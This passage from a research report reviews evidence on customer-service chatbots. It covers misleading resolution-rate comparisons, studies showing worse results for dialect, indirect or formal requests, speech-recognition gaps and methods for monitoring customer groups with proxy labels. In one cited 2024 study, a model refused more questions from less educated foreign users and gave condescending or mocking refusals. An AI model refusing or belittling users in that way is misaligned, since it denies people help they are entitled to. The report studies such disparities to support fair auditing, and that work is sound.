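Telecoms operators publish much less, and the figures that are available can change meaning as they are repeated. Which?'s *Response to Ofcom's consultation* (2026) compares two chatbots with two companies' customer service as a whole. It gives resolution rates of about 50% for EE's Aimee against 44% for BT across all channels, and about 60% for Vodafone's upgraded chatbot against 54% for Vodafone across all channels. Since most customers contact their provider by phone, these figures make the chatbots look about as good as people, or a little better. Which? draws that conclusion tentatively and warns that the sources measure "slightly different things", but the differences are considerable.

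| Figure | What it counts | Whose experience |
|---|---|---|
| Aimee, about 50% | Queries that ended without human intervention, which BT describes as resolved | EE customers, 2024 |
| Vodafone's chatbot, about 60% | "First-time resolution", by Vodafone's own test | Vodafone Portugal customers booking appointments, 2024 |
| BT, 44% | Complaints that customers considered completely resolved on first contact | BT broadband customers who complained, 2024 |
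| Vodafone, 54% | Complaints that customers considered completely resolved on first contact | Vodafone's UK mobile customers who complained, 2024 |

Wood's wording suggests that the Aimee figure is closer to an automation rate, so it may well include customers who gave up and closed the chat. The Vodafone figure comes from Vodafone's *Meet SuperTOBI* (2024), which announced that resolution had risen from 15% to 60% for appointment booking in one country. Booking an appointment is a fairly simple task with a clear end. Vodafone was still adding billing at the time, so a British customer can't infer much from the 60% about how the chatbot would handle "Why is my bill higher?"

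The figures for all channels come from Ofcom's *Comparing customer service* (2025) and cover only people who had complained. In 2024, that was about 18% of UK broadband customers (23% had a reason to complain, and 77% of those did) and about 10% of mobile customers. People who complain probably have harder problems than people who want to book an appointment, so these figures tend to make human agents look worse than they would on the chatbots' easier mix of questions. The standard is also stricter, because the customer decides whether the complaint was completely resolved.

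The comparison also mixes brands, because Aimee was still EE's chatbot when BT published the 50% figure. EE's own complaint figures were 50% for broadband and 48% for mobile, so using them removes most of the chatbot's apparent lead.

Some of the missing customers would count against the phone lines instead. In 2024, BT's broadband and landline callers abandoned 14% of their calls before reaching an adviser, while Vodafone's abandoned 2%, according to Ofcom. A fair comparison would count those calls as failures of the phone line and customers giving up on Aimee as failures of the chatbot. It would also have to compare the two channels on the same kinds of problem. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for a UK operator, so it is unclear whether Aimee resolves more or fewer problems than a person would.

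### Has anyone published a breakdown by customer group?

In their main texts, the T-Tech paper breaks its errors down by type and the Nubank paper breaks its results down by task, but neither gives a breakdown by customer group. Gupta and colleagues mention that live data might reveal "a consistent tNPS gap on a specific customer segment" (tNPS is the satisfaction score), but they don't name a segment or report a gap. The T-Tech review samples would have been too small to show much about a small group anyway.

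ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, ran a third large test. Gao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue*, split users evenly between the old and new models in community support and livestreams, which together covered 65% of traffic. In their headline result, which averages the two settings, issue resolution rose by 23.67% and transfers to people fell by 6.6%. That result doesn't include starting rates, and it is unclear whether the figures are relative changes or percentage points. If the old resolution rate had been a hypothetical 50%, the new one would be 61.8% if the increase is relative and 73.7% if it is in percentage points.

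*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports an experiment with human customer-service agents at Alibaba. It breaks down the results by agent rather than by customer, dividing the agents into five bands by their earlier performance. Generative AI reduced customer dissatisfaction about four times as much for agents in the first band as for those in the second, and made almost no difference in the fourth. The experiment didn't test a support chatbot, but it illustrates how an average effect can differ from the effect for almost everyone.

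Some published results for systems similar to support chatbots are broken down by type of customer. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) analysed randomised experiments at a large international online shop. In one, a chatbot that answered questions before a purchase raised sales by up to 16.3%. Across the shop's AI tools, newer, less active and lower-spending customers gained more than others, which runs against the worry that chatbots mainly help experienced customers.

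But the result is limited as evidence about support. The study compared the chatbot only with having no live help before buying, and it measured sales. A customer may buy because the chatbot gave a correct answer or because it gave a persuasive one, and the authors say they can't separate the two. They found no rise in returns and no fall in ratings, which makes widespread bad advice less likely, but they didn't measure whether the answers were right.

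In the closest telecoms case, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) studied a large company that replaced the recorded menus on its phone line with a voice-based AI system. Another abstract describing the experiment reports that complaints fell more among older customers, women and people used to the old menus. Again, two of the groups one might have worried about seem to have gained more than average. However, the system predates today's language-model chatbots, and being easier to use than a phone menu is a low standard. Complaints could also have fallen because some customers gave up instead of complaining.

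The published breakdowns give no example of a group that got worse service, and their limited evidence points slightly the other way. None of them covers wrong answers from a language-model support chatbot. As of December 2026, no operator appears to have published error or resolution rates for such a chatbot by customer group. For T-Tech's groups, an outsider can calculate only the ceiling described in the previous section.

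### What to ask an operator for

An operator should already hold most of these figures, or be able to work them out from its records:

- The number of conversations behind each rate, and which conversations the firm left out before it started counting.
- The share of conversations that ended without a human agent and without the customer returning through any channel, within 48 hours and within five days.
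- Who decides that a problem is "resolved": the customer, a reviewer or nobody.
- The survey response rate and the number of negative ratings, for the chatbot and for human agents.
- Satisfaction among everyone who started with the chatbot, including customers it handed off.
- The critical error rate for the old system as well as the new one, with the written rule and the number of conversations reviewed.
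- All of the above by customer group, before and after the launch, with the number of conversations in each group.

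## Weighing the evidence that chatbots serve some groups worse

No operator appears to have published error rates by customer group, so the evidence has to come from surveys and from experiments on similar systems. This evidence gives good support to the claim that how customers word a request affects whether they get help. It gives less reason to think that current models give customers worse answers merely because of who they are.

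### Experiments closest to customer service

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that most resembles a support chatbot at work. It used τ-bench, a set of practice tasks in which an AI agent looks up a shop's orders and changes or returns them under the shop's rules. A second language model usually plays the customer, but the researchers recruited people, who each worked through four of 18 tasks by typing. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A task counted as a success only if the shop's database was exactly right at the end and the customer had received all the necessary information.

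The US participants were White people who said they mostly used Standard American English and Black people who said they mostly used African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary.

| Age | Success rate, Standard American English | Success rate, AAVE | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 8.2 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 12.3 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 18.7 |
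| All ages | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.2 |

The overall gap is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), even after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Age by itself was no disadvantage, since older speakers of Standard American English did slightly better than younger ones. The largest gap, among people over 55, is the least certain because the oldest AAVE group had only 22 people, who completed at most 88 conversations, while most groups had about 40 people. A rough calculation that treats the conversations as independent puts the true gap for people over 55 between 6 and 31 points.

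Young participants from India, Kenya and Nigeria had success rates of 46.2%, 43.5% and 43.7%, a little below the 49.2% for young speakers of Standard American English. The differences between countries could easily be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that every unfamiliar variety of English lowers success rates.

The study also doesn't show why AAVE speakers did worse. The biggest difference was in how often the agent took the right kind of action with the wrong details, such as exchanging an item for the wrong replacement. This happened in 39.0% of AAVE speakers' tasks and 25.2% of the others'. The agent may have misread the dialect. But participants wrote their own messages, so the two groups may also have asked for slightly different things, and dialect coincided with race. When the researchers examined 45 failed conversations with human participants, they blamed the participant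 alone for 62% and the agent alone for 24%. Real customers know what they want better than people working from a task sheet, so the gap might be smaller in practice. But a good human agent would catch some of the customer's mistakes by asking questions, so the service can still be at fault when the customer makes the first mistake.

The simulated customers would have hidden the problem. Seshadri and colleagues chose the tasks so that GPT-4o, playing the customer, succeeded half the time on average. Standard American English speakers succeeded at almost exactly that rate, but the rate for AAVE speakers was about 11 points lower. The match for Standard American English speakers was partly luck, because the simulation underestimated success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on some moderate ones. The simulated customers also used words like "please" and "sorry" in 39% of their messages,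 twice as often as people did. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and also found that the simulators were too cooperative, which made the agent look more successful than it was.

Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, has shown a similar weakness. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) tested it through the ordinary mobile app. They took questions that Amazon had suggested or shoppers had asked, and used software to rewrite them in five dialects, including Appalachian, Indian and African American English. They also removed capitals and punctuation and added typing errors, which gave 720 versions. Rufus gave lower-quality answers to the dialect versions, and typing errors made this worse. For example, it gave the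 care instructions when asked "is this jacket machine washable?" but offered links to other jackets when asked "this here jacket machine washable?" The audit covered the whole product, including its search of Amazon's catalogue, but the questions were about shopping and no real customers were involved.

### The same request in different words

Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Request*, avoided the main ambiguity in the τ-bench study by changing only the wording of each request. They tested email assistants, which, like support chatbots, answer from retrieved text and call tools. The main model was OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra, which is much newer than GPT-4o. One test had 400 questions about an email archive, and the other two, ToolTalk and WorkBench, required the assistant to carry out tasks.

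| Change in wording | Answers from emails (normally 92.8% correct) | ToolTalk (normally 52.7% successful) | WorkBench (normally 90.7% successful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian English | −3.9 | −14.7 | (−1.9) |
| Singapore English | −2.6 | −8.7 | −7.0 |
| Black South African English | −2.7 | (0.0) | (−0.7) |
| Nigerian English | −2.7 | (−6.8) | (−0.4) |
| Indirect request | −3.2 | −22.4 | −10.7 |
| Formal request | (−1.0) | −13.9 | −12.2 |

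The changes are in percentage points, and those in brackets could be due to chance. Each test has its own definition of success, so the columns aren't directly comparable.

The losses on email questions are small in absolute terms but large relative to the few errors there were to begin with. With Indian English, wrong answers rose from about 7% to about 11%, an increase of about half. If customers using Indian English made up 4% of a firm's traffic, 3.9 extra errors per hundred of their conversations would raise its overall error rate by only 0.16 percentage points.

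Software produced these dialects too, inserting every feature it could of those linguists have documented for each one. Chen and colleagues call this a deliberate worst case. Few people use every feature of their dialect in every sentence, especially when writing to a company, so the losses for real speakers are probably smaller.

The results for indirect and formal requests may matter to more customers. An indirect request hints at what the person wants, such as "I'm not sure this bill can be right" instead of "Check my bill." With indirect and formal requests, the assistants mostly failed by leaving out steps. On WorkBench, the share of tasks in which the assistant called no tool rose from 0.4% to 12.2% when the request was formal. A reviewer who looks only for false statements could miss these failures, because the reply may contain none. If older customers write more formally than younger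 ones, which the study didn't examine, they would encounter these failures more often.

Some of the harm depends on how the firm builds its system. Burying a request in chatter lowered scores by 26 points with keyword search, because the search no longer found the right email, but by only 3 points with a newer kind of search. T-Tech's model writes its own short search queries, which may protect its customers from this problem. Better search helped much less with dialect, where the assistant found the right email almost as often as before but then answered worse.

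A stronger model did not fix this either. Chen and colleagues compared three models. The most accurate on standard requests, gpt-5.6-terra, had statistically clear losses in six of eight dialect tests, while Kimi-K2.6, a weaker model, had none.

### What models do with a description of the user

In an older line of research, researchers tell the model about the user and check whether its answers change. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put short biographies before multiple-choice questions and compared the results with those for the same questions without a biography. They tested three models that were current in early 2024. In one experiment, the biographies differed only in country and education. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 science questions that each model answered correctly.

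| Description of the user | Claude Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6 | 96.2 | 88.7 |
| US, highly educated | 94.1 | 95.4 | 67.4 |
| US, less educated | 91.7 | 96.2 | 74.3 |
| Iran, highly educated | 94.8 | 96.0 | 77.0 |
| Iran, less educated | 69.3 | 95.4 | 66.0 |

Claude's accuracy fell by 26 points with the less educated Iranian's biography, while GPT-4's barely changed. Llama did badly with every biography, and worse with the highly educated American's than with the less educated American's, so the extra text seems to have distracted it regardless of content. Only Claude's result is good evidence that a model treats less educated users worse.

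In the other experiments, which also varied how well users wrote English, Claude refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. The researchers judged 44% of its refusals to less educated users to be condescending or mocking. However, many of the biographies were caricatures. One introduced Alexei, from a "small village in Russia", who fishes, mends old cars and speaks English "but not fancy, yes?" Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that such biographies may have exaggerated the effects.

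Irrelevant descriptions of the user affected later models' accuracy less. In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave six models factual questions along with descriptions of the user that were unrelated to the topic. On one set of medical questions, adding a description lowered Claude Sonnet 3's accuracy from 40% to 18%, but lowered the newer Sonnet 3.5's only from 53% to 44%. On trivia, Sonnet 3.5 was right about 92% to 93% of the time with or without a description.

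A short instruction telling the model that it was an objective question-answering assistant also helped, cutting the relative change in Sonnet 3.5's accuracy on one set of questions from 22% to 0.3%. Every support chatbot already has standing instructions, so adding this one would be easy. Even with the instruction, though, Sonnet 3.5's accuracy on very hard science questions still fell from 54.7% with no description to 48.5% when the description suggested a poor reader.

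Stronger models may therefore be learning to ignore irrelevant facts about the user without getting better at handling unfamiliar wording. That would explain why the two lines of research have produced conflicting results on whether stronger models help.

*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, September 2026) looks at fluency without giving the chatbot any biography of the user. The researchers had a language model translate Chinese users' requests into English at different levels of skill, then collected replies to 5,000 of these from 34 models that anyone can download. A one-point improvement in one aspect of the English, on a four-point scale, went with a gain of 0.04 to 0.14 points in the quality of the reply, on a five-point scale. A tenfold increase in model size went with a gain of 0.21 points.

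This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The requests were for writing help, such as summaries and fiction, where quality is a matter of degree. One of the aspects of the requests that mattered most was "content", which includes how fully the writer develops an idea, and anybody would give a worse reply to a request that explains less. Among pairs of requests with similar meanings, better grammar went with slightly *worse* replies. A language model graded the replies, and its scores agreed only moderately with people's. Such graders can also be biased. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) found that 18 models reversed between 5% and 13% of their judgements in fairness tests.

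Some dialect figures also need careful interpretation. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports that models lost between 0.9 and 18.7 points when questions were in African American or Indian English. But these figures cover only the questions that each model had answered correctly in Standard American English. Each model therefore started at 100%, so rewording the questions could lower its score but not raise it. A fair estimate would also count the questions that the model got right only in dialect.

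### Voice agents

Many voice agents convert speech to text first, so errors can occur before the language model receives the request. Researchers measure this step by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number spoken. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, treats racial disparities in speech recognition as established. These disparities were well known by 2020, before today's voice agents existed.

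According to *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026), speech recognition is also often less accurate for older adults than for younger ones, and it is worse for people with Parkinson's disease, Down syndrome or dysarthria (difficulty controlling the muscles used in speech). In one earlier study it cites, the word error rate was between 15% and 34% for older people with normal cognition, and between 23% and 34% for people with memory complaints, mild cognitive impairment or dementia. These ranges overlap considerably, so the impairment may have made little difference on some tasks.

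*Back to Basics* (2026), which tested seven speech recognisers on recordings of children, older adults and people with accents, points to a cause. Developers train and test these systems mainly on working-age adults who speak fairly standard varieties, so the systems get less training on older voices, which can be hoarse, breathy, quiet or slow.

Small differences in recognition can become large differences in service when a caller has to read out an account number. Suppose a system mishears 5% of digits from one group and 10% from another, with errors independent from digit to digit. It would get an entire eight-digit number right 66% of the time for the first group (0.95⁸) and 43% of the time for the second (0.9⁸). Asking callers to repeat the number would help both groups, but callers in the second would have to repeat it more often.

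*τ-Voice* (2026) measures how far voice agents lag behind text agents on service tasks like those in τ-bench. A strong text model completed 85% of tasks. Voice agents completed 31% to 51% with clean audio, and 26% to 38% under realistic conditions that included noise and interruptions. The callers were simulated, with a variety of accents. In one example, noise and an unfamiliar accent cause the agent to mishear a customer's name, so the customer fails the identity check. The realistic conditions combine several difficulties, so the drop doesn't show how much of the harm comes from accent.

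*Voice Agents* found evidence on language, accent and age separately, but little on combinations of these or on what happens to people over time. An older caller with a strong accent and a bad line may or may not have a much harder time than any of the separate studies suggests. The results for AAVE speakers over 55 are a reason to check, although those participants typed rather than spoke.

### Customers in financial difficulty

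Some customers are less satisfied whether or not they use a chatbot. The National Audit Office's *Regulating water, energy and broadband to protect consumers in vulnerable circumstances* (2026) examined how three UK regulators protect such consumers. ISPreview, a broadband news site, reported that satisfaction among financially vulnerable broadband customers was 4 percentage points below average.

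This is a baseline gap, present however customers had contacted their provider. It could reflect the price of broadband, slow connections, long waits on the phone or the strain of being short of money. The survey didn't compare people who had used a chatbot with people who hadn't, or the same customers before and after a launch. Too few people also used chatbots for them to explain much of the gap. In the Ofcom survey described earlier, only 6% of adult internet users had used a telecoms company's chatbot in the past year. If the share was similar among financially vulnerable customers, chatbots would have had to lower their users' satisfaction by about 67 points to account for the whole gap.

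An operator can still use the gap as a baseline. If financially vulnerable customers remain 4 points less satisfied after a chatbot launches, that is no evidence against the chatbot, but an increase to 8 points would be worth investigating. Nubank's debt-management gap is closer to being evidence about chatbots because it compares a chatbot with human agents on the same kind of problem.

### Evidence of small differences

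Several studies have looked for unequal treatment and found little. The simplest of these studies change only the user's name. *EconEvals* (2025) gave language models 36 names associated with Black or White men and women before testing their economic decisions. No model's scores differed significantly between the Black and White names. Only Gemini 3 Pro Preview's scores differed significantly between men's names (12.3%) and women's names (13.0%).

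*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes another null result, from Vohra and Ravikiran. They announced their comparisons in advance and tested job applications, loan applications and medical cases that differed only by name. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Asking the model to rank the applications instead of rating them made about as much difference as changing the names. The same review describes a study in which models gave less favourable advice about people with names associated with women and racial minorities, so the results for names are mixed.

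These tests mostly concern people whom a model is assessing, whereas a support chatbot is talking to the person affected. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) makes this distinction and studies the second case, using the first names of ChatGPT's users. It also shows how fragile such findings can be. In one example, a difference in the pattern of replies to two names disappeared when "5" was replaced with "some" in the request. Akpinar and colleagues cite the study for finding harmful gender stereotypes in open-ended creative tasks, which a telecoms chatbot should rarely be doing.

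In a setting more like customer service, *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (2025) tested six models on invented library enquiries. The researchers trained software to guess the enquirer's group from the words in the reply. If the replies didn't differ between groups, the software should guess race or ethnicity correctly one time in six, and it barely did better than that. This method would catch a difference in tone or vocabulary, but not a wrong answer worded much like a correct one.

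*Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) found that GPT-4 and a Llama model were equally willing to give career advice to users of different ages, genders and nationalities, but the tone and quality of the interaction varied with the user's identity.

These small differences don't contradict the larger ones for dialect. A model can answer a request without using the customer's name, but it has to interpret any dialect or indirect phrasing in the text. If a firm swaps only the names in its test conversations and finds no difference, it can't conclude that its chatbot serves everyone equally, because it hasn't tested dialect or indirect phrasing, which are more likely to cause problems.

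### Groups that may gain

The alternative to a chatbot is often a phone queue. The National Audit Office's *Millions unaware of available support with household bills as debt soars* (2026) reports that a third of customers didn't find it easy to contact their broadband provider when something went wrong. A chatbot that answers at night could help people who work during call-centre hours. One that works by text could help customers who are deaf or find phone calls difficult, and the τ-Voice results suggest it would make fewer mistakes than a voice agent. These expectations are reasonable, but none of the studies here measured whether such customers got their problems solved.

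There is some direct evidence about older people. In *Helping the Helper* (2026), 34 adults aged 63 to 91 rated technical help written by a language model. In 82% of responses they said they could follow the solution, and in another 13% they said "maybe". These ratings are encouraging, but people who think they can follow a solution may still fail to fix the problem. The earlier phone-line experiment, in which complaints fell more among older customers, is also encouraging.

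Customers who are more comfortable in another language could gain too, depending on the language. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) found that models understood Spanish and Italian better than English, but did consistently badly in Greek and Japanese. An operator can't assume a chatbot that works well in one foreign language will work well in another.

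### How far the results carry over to a support chatbot

Most of the effects of describing the user should be weaker in a support chatbot, because customers seldom say much about themselves and standing instructions can tell the model to focus on the question. But a chatbot that fetches a customer's profile, as Nubank's card-delivery chatbot does, may give the model an age, name or address even if the customer never mentions it.

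Fixed policies and retrieved text protect less against the effects of wording than one might expect. *Out of Style* (2025) found that systems which retrieve text were more sensitive to changes in formality, politeness and grammar than language models working alone, because an error in the search carries through to the answer. Chen and colleagues' email test, probably the best guide for policy questions, suggests a loss of up to about 4 points for heavy dialect, and less for the lighter dialect that most customers are likely to write. Possibly only a few of the extra errors would be critical.

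For tasks that require tools, the possible losses range from nothing to more than 20 points, which is too wide a range for planning. Support chatbots have some advantages. Nubank's card-delivery chatbot has three tools, compared with 28 in ToolTalk, so it has fewer ways to choose wrongly. Customers can also correct a misunderstanding or ask for a person. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens scored only the first reply, and ToolTalk restored the correct conversation before each turn, so neither test measured whether people recover from a misunderstanding. Customers who write fluently may find it easier to rephrase a failed request, which could widen the gap over the course of a conversation.

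The dialects are also a poor match for a British operator's customers. Harvey and colleagues mention an earlier study that included Scottish and Irish English, but it covered stereotyping and condescension in replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A firm that wants to know whether its chatbot understands a customer from Glasgow would have to test that itself.

The audit of Rufus came closest to measuring a live deployment, but it used the researchers' own questions. Besides the missing error rates, there appear to be no published figures on how often customers who write in dialect or have a disability give up on a live support chatbot or wait for a handoff. There also seem to be none on how often such a chatbot misses a request for help from someone in debt. A firm could get much of this from its own conversation logs, if it can decide which groups to look for and recognise them.

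## Choosing which groups to monitor and finding out who belongs to them

It is better for an operator to start with the errors that could hurt someone and work out who would suffer most from them. Breaking results down by whatever the customer database already holds, such as age, region and tariff, is easy but may miss the customers most likely to come to harm.

### Drawing up the list

For each harmful error, the operator should ask who is most likely to encounter it and who would lose most from it. Suppose a chatbot explains a bill correctly but fails to mention the social tariff, a cheaper plan for people on low incomes. Most customers lose nothing, but an eligible customer of one large broadband provider could miss out on £60 to £144 a year, according to the National Audit Office, and only 34% of eligible broadband customers know that social tariffs exist. The operator should therefore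 monitor low-income customers who ask about their bills, since most of them won't know to ask for the tariff.

A very small group belongs on the list if an error could seriously harm its members. The National Audit Office gives the example of telecare devices, such as personal alarms. In December 2025, Ofcom fined Virgin Media £23.8 million for failing to protect customers who relied on them while it moved landlines from analogue to digital. A chatbot could do similar harm by giving one of these customers wrong advice about their line, although the Virgin Media case wasn't about a chatbot.

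This method depends on the imagination of whoever draws up the list, so the operator should then add groups from a checklist:

- Legally protected traits, such as age, disability, ethnicity and sex, even if nobody can say in advance how the chatbot would fail these customers.
- Temporary circumstances, such as bereavement, illness, job loss and debt.
- Language, channel, device and type of request, which describe the conversation more than the person and are usually the easiest to record.

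Account flags for temporary circumstances need a date as well as a label. Someone whose partner died last month needs different help from someone whose partner died six years ago, but without a date the flag may look the same for both.

One definition of a group can include several times as many people as another. ISPreview's *Ofcom find 532000 UK homes taking social broadband and mobile tariffs* (2026) gives two figures that could define a debt group. Between 1% and 1.1% of mobile contracts had missed two or more regular payments in a year, while 5% of households said they had difficulty affording their mobile service. If these customers used the chatbot as often as everyone else, 10,000 conversations would include about 100 from the narrower group or 500 from the broader one. An overall critical error rate of 0.7% would mean 70 errors, and if all of them fell within the group, its own error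 rate would be 70% under the narrower definition or 14% under the broader one. The narrower definition identifies the people in the worst trouble, but it leaves out those who pay their phone bill by going without something else.

A hypothetical mobile operator might end up with this list:

| Group | Error to look for | Possible source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Customers behind on payments | Explains the charge but misses the need for help | Billing records |
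| Recently bereaved people | Asks for the dead customer's login | Conversation, account flag |
| Seriously ill or disabled customers | Misses a request for urgent help | Account flag, conversation |
| Customers who rely on a personal alarm | Gives wrong advice about a lost connection | Account flag |
| Deaf customers | Sends them to a voice line | Stated access need |
| Customers aged 75 or over | Leaves a task unfinished | Date of birth |
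| Ethnic minority customers | Any critical error | Voluntary survey |
| Dialect speakers | Misreads the request | Survey, conversation |
| People writing in Welsh or Polish | Misstates a policy | Conversation |
| Voice callers on a bad line | Mishears an account number | Call records |
| Pay-as-you-go customers | Cannot find the customer's record | Account type |
| People reporting a stolen phone | Delays blocking it | Type of request |

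These groups overlap, so their traffic shares don't add up to 100%, and the operator has to apply the formula for the aggregate rate to one trait at a time. A group with no usable label yet should stay on the list with a note that nobody is monitoring it.

Ethnicity and dialect have separate rows because the two breakdowns can reveal different problems. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes social categories, such as race, from properties that an observer can see, such as skin tone. If a chatbot misreads a dialect, a breakdown by ethnicity will dilute the effect, because many members of the ethnic group write standard English. A breakdown by dialect is better for locating the fault, but it can't show whether an ethnic group as a whole gets worse service, which may matter more in a discrimination case.

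### Where the labels come from

| Source | Most useful for | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Account flags | Lasting needs | People who never told the operator, or whose circumstances have changed |
| Stated language or access needs | Language and format | People who manage without asking, and relatives using the account |
| Voluntary survey | Ethnicity, disability, first language | People who don't answer |
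| Proxy labels | Rough estimates for large groups | Members with an untypical name, address or writing style |
| Traits visible in the conversation | Language, dialect, recent events | People who don't mention the trait, or give up before they do |

Account flags are convenient but can be very incomplete. The National Audit Office reports that in 2024–25, 13% of households were on their water company's register of customers who need extra help, while the regulator estimated that about half could be eligible. If everyone on the register was eligible, about 43% of unregistered households (37 of every 87) could also have been eligible. Comparing registered with unregistered households would therefore put many vulnerable households in the comparison group.

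Banks and insurers have the same difficulty. Lees, a researcher at the charity Money and Mental Health, cites research for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority in which only 42% of customers in vulnerable circumstances had told their provider about them. According to Health & Protection's *Vulnerable customers fear talking to financial providers*, only 19% felt their provider had encouraged them to do so. MPA's *Many vulnerable customers do not get needed support* lists concerns including embarrassment (37%), fear of different treatment (24%) and worry about getting a worse deal (23%).

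Flagged customers may also get better service than unflagged ones. FCA's *Financial Vulnerability Review Report* found that people who disclosed their circumstances mostly got the right support, and energy customers on a register are 5 percentage points more satisfied than those who aren't. A low error rate among flagged customers is therefore weak evidence that the rest are served well. Mobile operators hold some such information. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2025) explains that the regulator collects information about vulnerable customers every year for a 5% sample of each mobile provider's residential customers, but can't normally publish it.

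A voluntary survey is the best source for traits that only the customer can state, but people who have just had a bad experience may ignore it. An operator can reduce this problem by surveying a random sample of customers at another time and linking their answers to later conversations, so that non-response can't depend on how those conversations went. The operator can also use the same sample to check other labels, for instance by counting how many customers labelled "dialect speaker" agree with the label.

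Some traits are much easier than others to recognise in text. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) trained software to pick out subsets of online comments, with a person confirming which comments belonged. The software needed only a few hundred labelled examples to find comments about women or Christians accurately, but it barely improved at recognising comments that readers had marked "sad" or "disagree", even with close to 1,000. A different classifier, after careful tuning, reached 85.8% accuracy on "disagree" with 250 examples. By analogy, software should recognise a mention of bereavement more easily than distress. However, accuracy is a poor test for rare traits, because if 5% of customers are distressed, software that never labels anyone as distressed is right 95% of the time.

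Labels from conversations can also be skewed towards people the chatbot served badly. A customer whose problem is solved in two messages may never mention a bereavement, whereas someone who has been stuck for twenty minutes probably will. Bereaved customers would then appear to get worse service even if the chatbot served them as well as everyone else. Using only the customer's first message largely avoids this, but it finds fewer people.

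### Guessing from a surname and address

When firms have no record of customers' ethnicity, they can estimate it from surnames and addresses. US financial regulators have used this method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, to look for discrimination by car-loan companies, and it helped to support a $98 million fine. It starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to each group, then adjusts for where the customer lives:

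P(group | surname, area) = P(group | surname) × P(area | group) ÷ the sum of that product over all groups

Suppose 40% of people with a customer's surname belong to group A, and the customer lives in a district that is home to 1% of all members of group A but only 0.1% of everyone else. Multiplying the surname and district shares gives 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004 for group A and 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0006 for everyone else. The customer's chance of belonging to group A is therefore 0.004 ÷ (0.004 + 0.0006), or about 87%. The formula assumes that surname and area are unrelated within each group, which is false when relatives live near each other.

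Firms often turn the probability into a yes-or-no label, and mistakes in the labels put some customers in the wrong group. A hypothetical chatbot makes errors in 12% of a group's conversations and 4% of everyone else's. Only 60% of the customers labelled as members belong to the group, and so do 2% of those labelled as non-members.

- Labelled customers: 0.60 × 12% + 0.40 × 4% = 8.8%
- Unlabelled customers: 0.02 × 12% + 0.98 × 4% = 4.2%

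The measured gap is about 4.6 points, although the true gap is 8. In general, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by the difference between the two membership shares, here 0.60 − 0.02 = 0.58. An operator that knew those shares from a survey could divide the measured gap by 0.58 to recover the true gap. The same rule applies to incomplete account flags. With the water registers, the measured gap would be only about 57% of the true gap.

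The correction works only if mislabelled customers get the same service as other members of their true group, and often they don't. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) tested a version of the method that also uses first names. They linked 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who had stated their own race, to average car insurance premiums for their age, gender and postal area. The proxy was right for 81% of voters overall, but it labelled about a third of those who described themselves as Black as White.

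By self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than White voters'. Errors in the proxy labels mix the two groups, which should have shrunk the gap to $1.71, but the gap measured with those labels was $3.42. This is probably because both the proxy and the premiums depend on address. If Black voters in mostly White areas with lower premiums are especially likely to be labeled "White", those left in the "Black" group live disproportionately in areas with higher premiums.

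Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, use two invented neighbourhoods to show how guessing people's groups can exaggerate a gap. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood, where 70 people belong to group A and 30 to group B, and nobody in the poor one, where the numbers are reversed. The true approval rates are 70% for group A and 30% for group B, a gap of 40 points. Assigning everyone to their neighbourhood's majority group makes the gap look like 100 points. The researchers propose counting each person partly in both groups, in proportion to their probability of belonging to each, which in this example gives exactly 40 points.

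This weighting is reliable only if neighbours from different groups get the same results. People monitoring a chatbot often worry that they don't, because one of them writes in a dialect. Suppose a chatbot makes errors for 12% of group B and 4% of group A in both neighbourhoods. The true gap is 8 percentage points, but the yes-or-no labels would show a gap of 3.2 points and the weighted version only 1.3.

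*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) offers another correction, which assumes that surname makes no difference to the outcome once race, address and other recorded traits are known. That might hold for a text chatbot, but not for a voice agent that mishears unfamiliar surnames during the identity check. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) cites work showing that even accurate proxies don't necessarily give accurate estimates of a gap between groups. An operator should check any proxy against a sample of customers who have stated the trait themselves, and shouldn't treat a small gap between proxy groups as evidence of equal service.

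### Searching for groups nobody named

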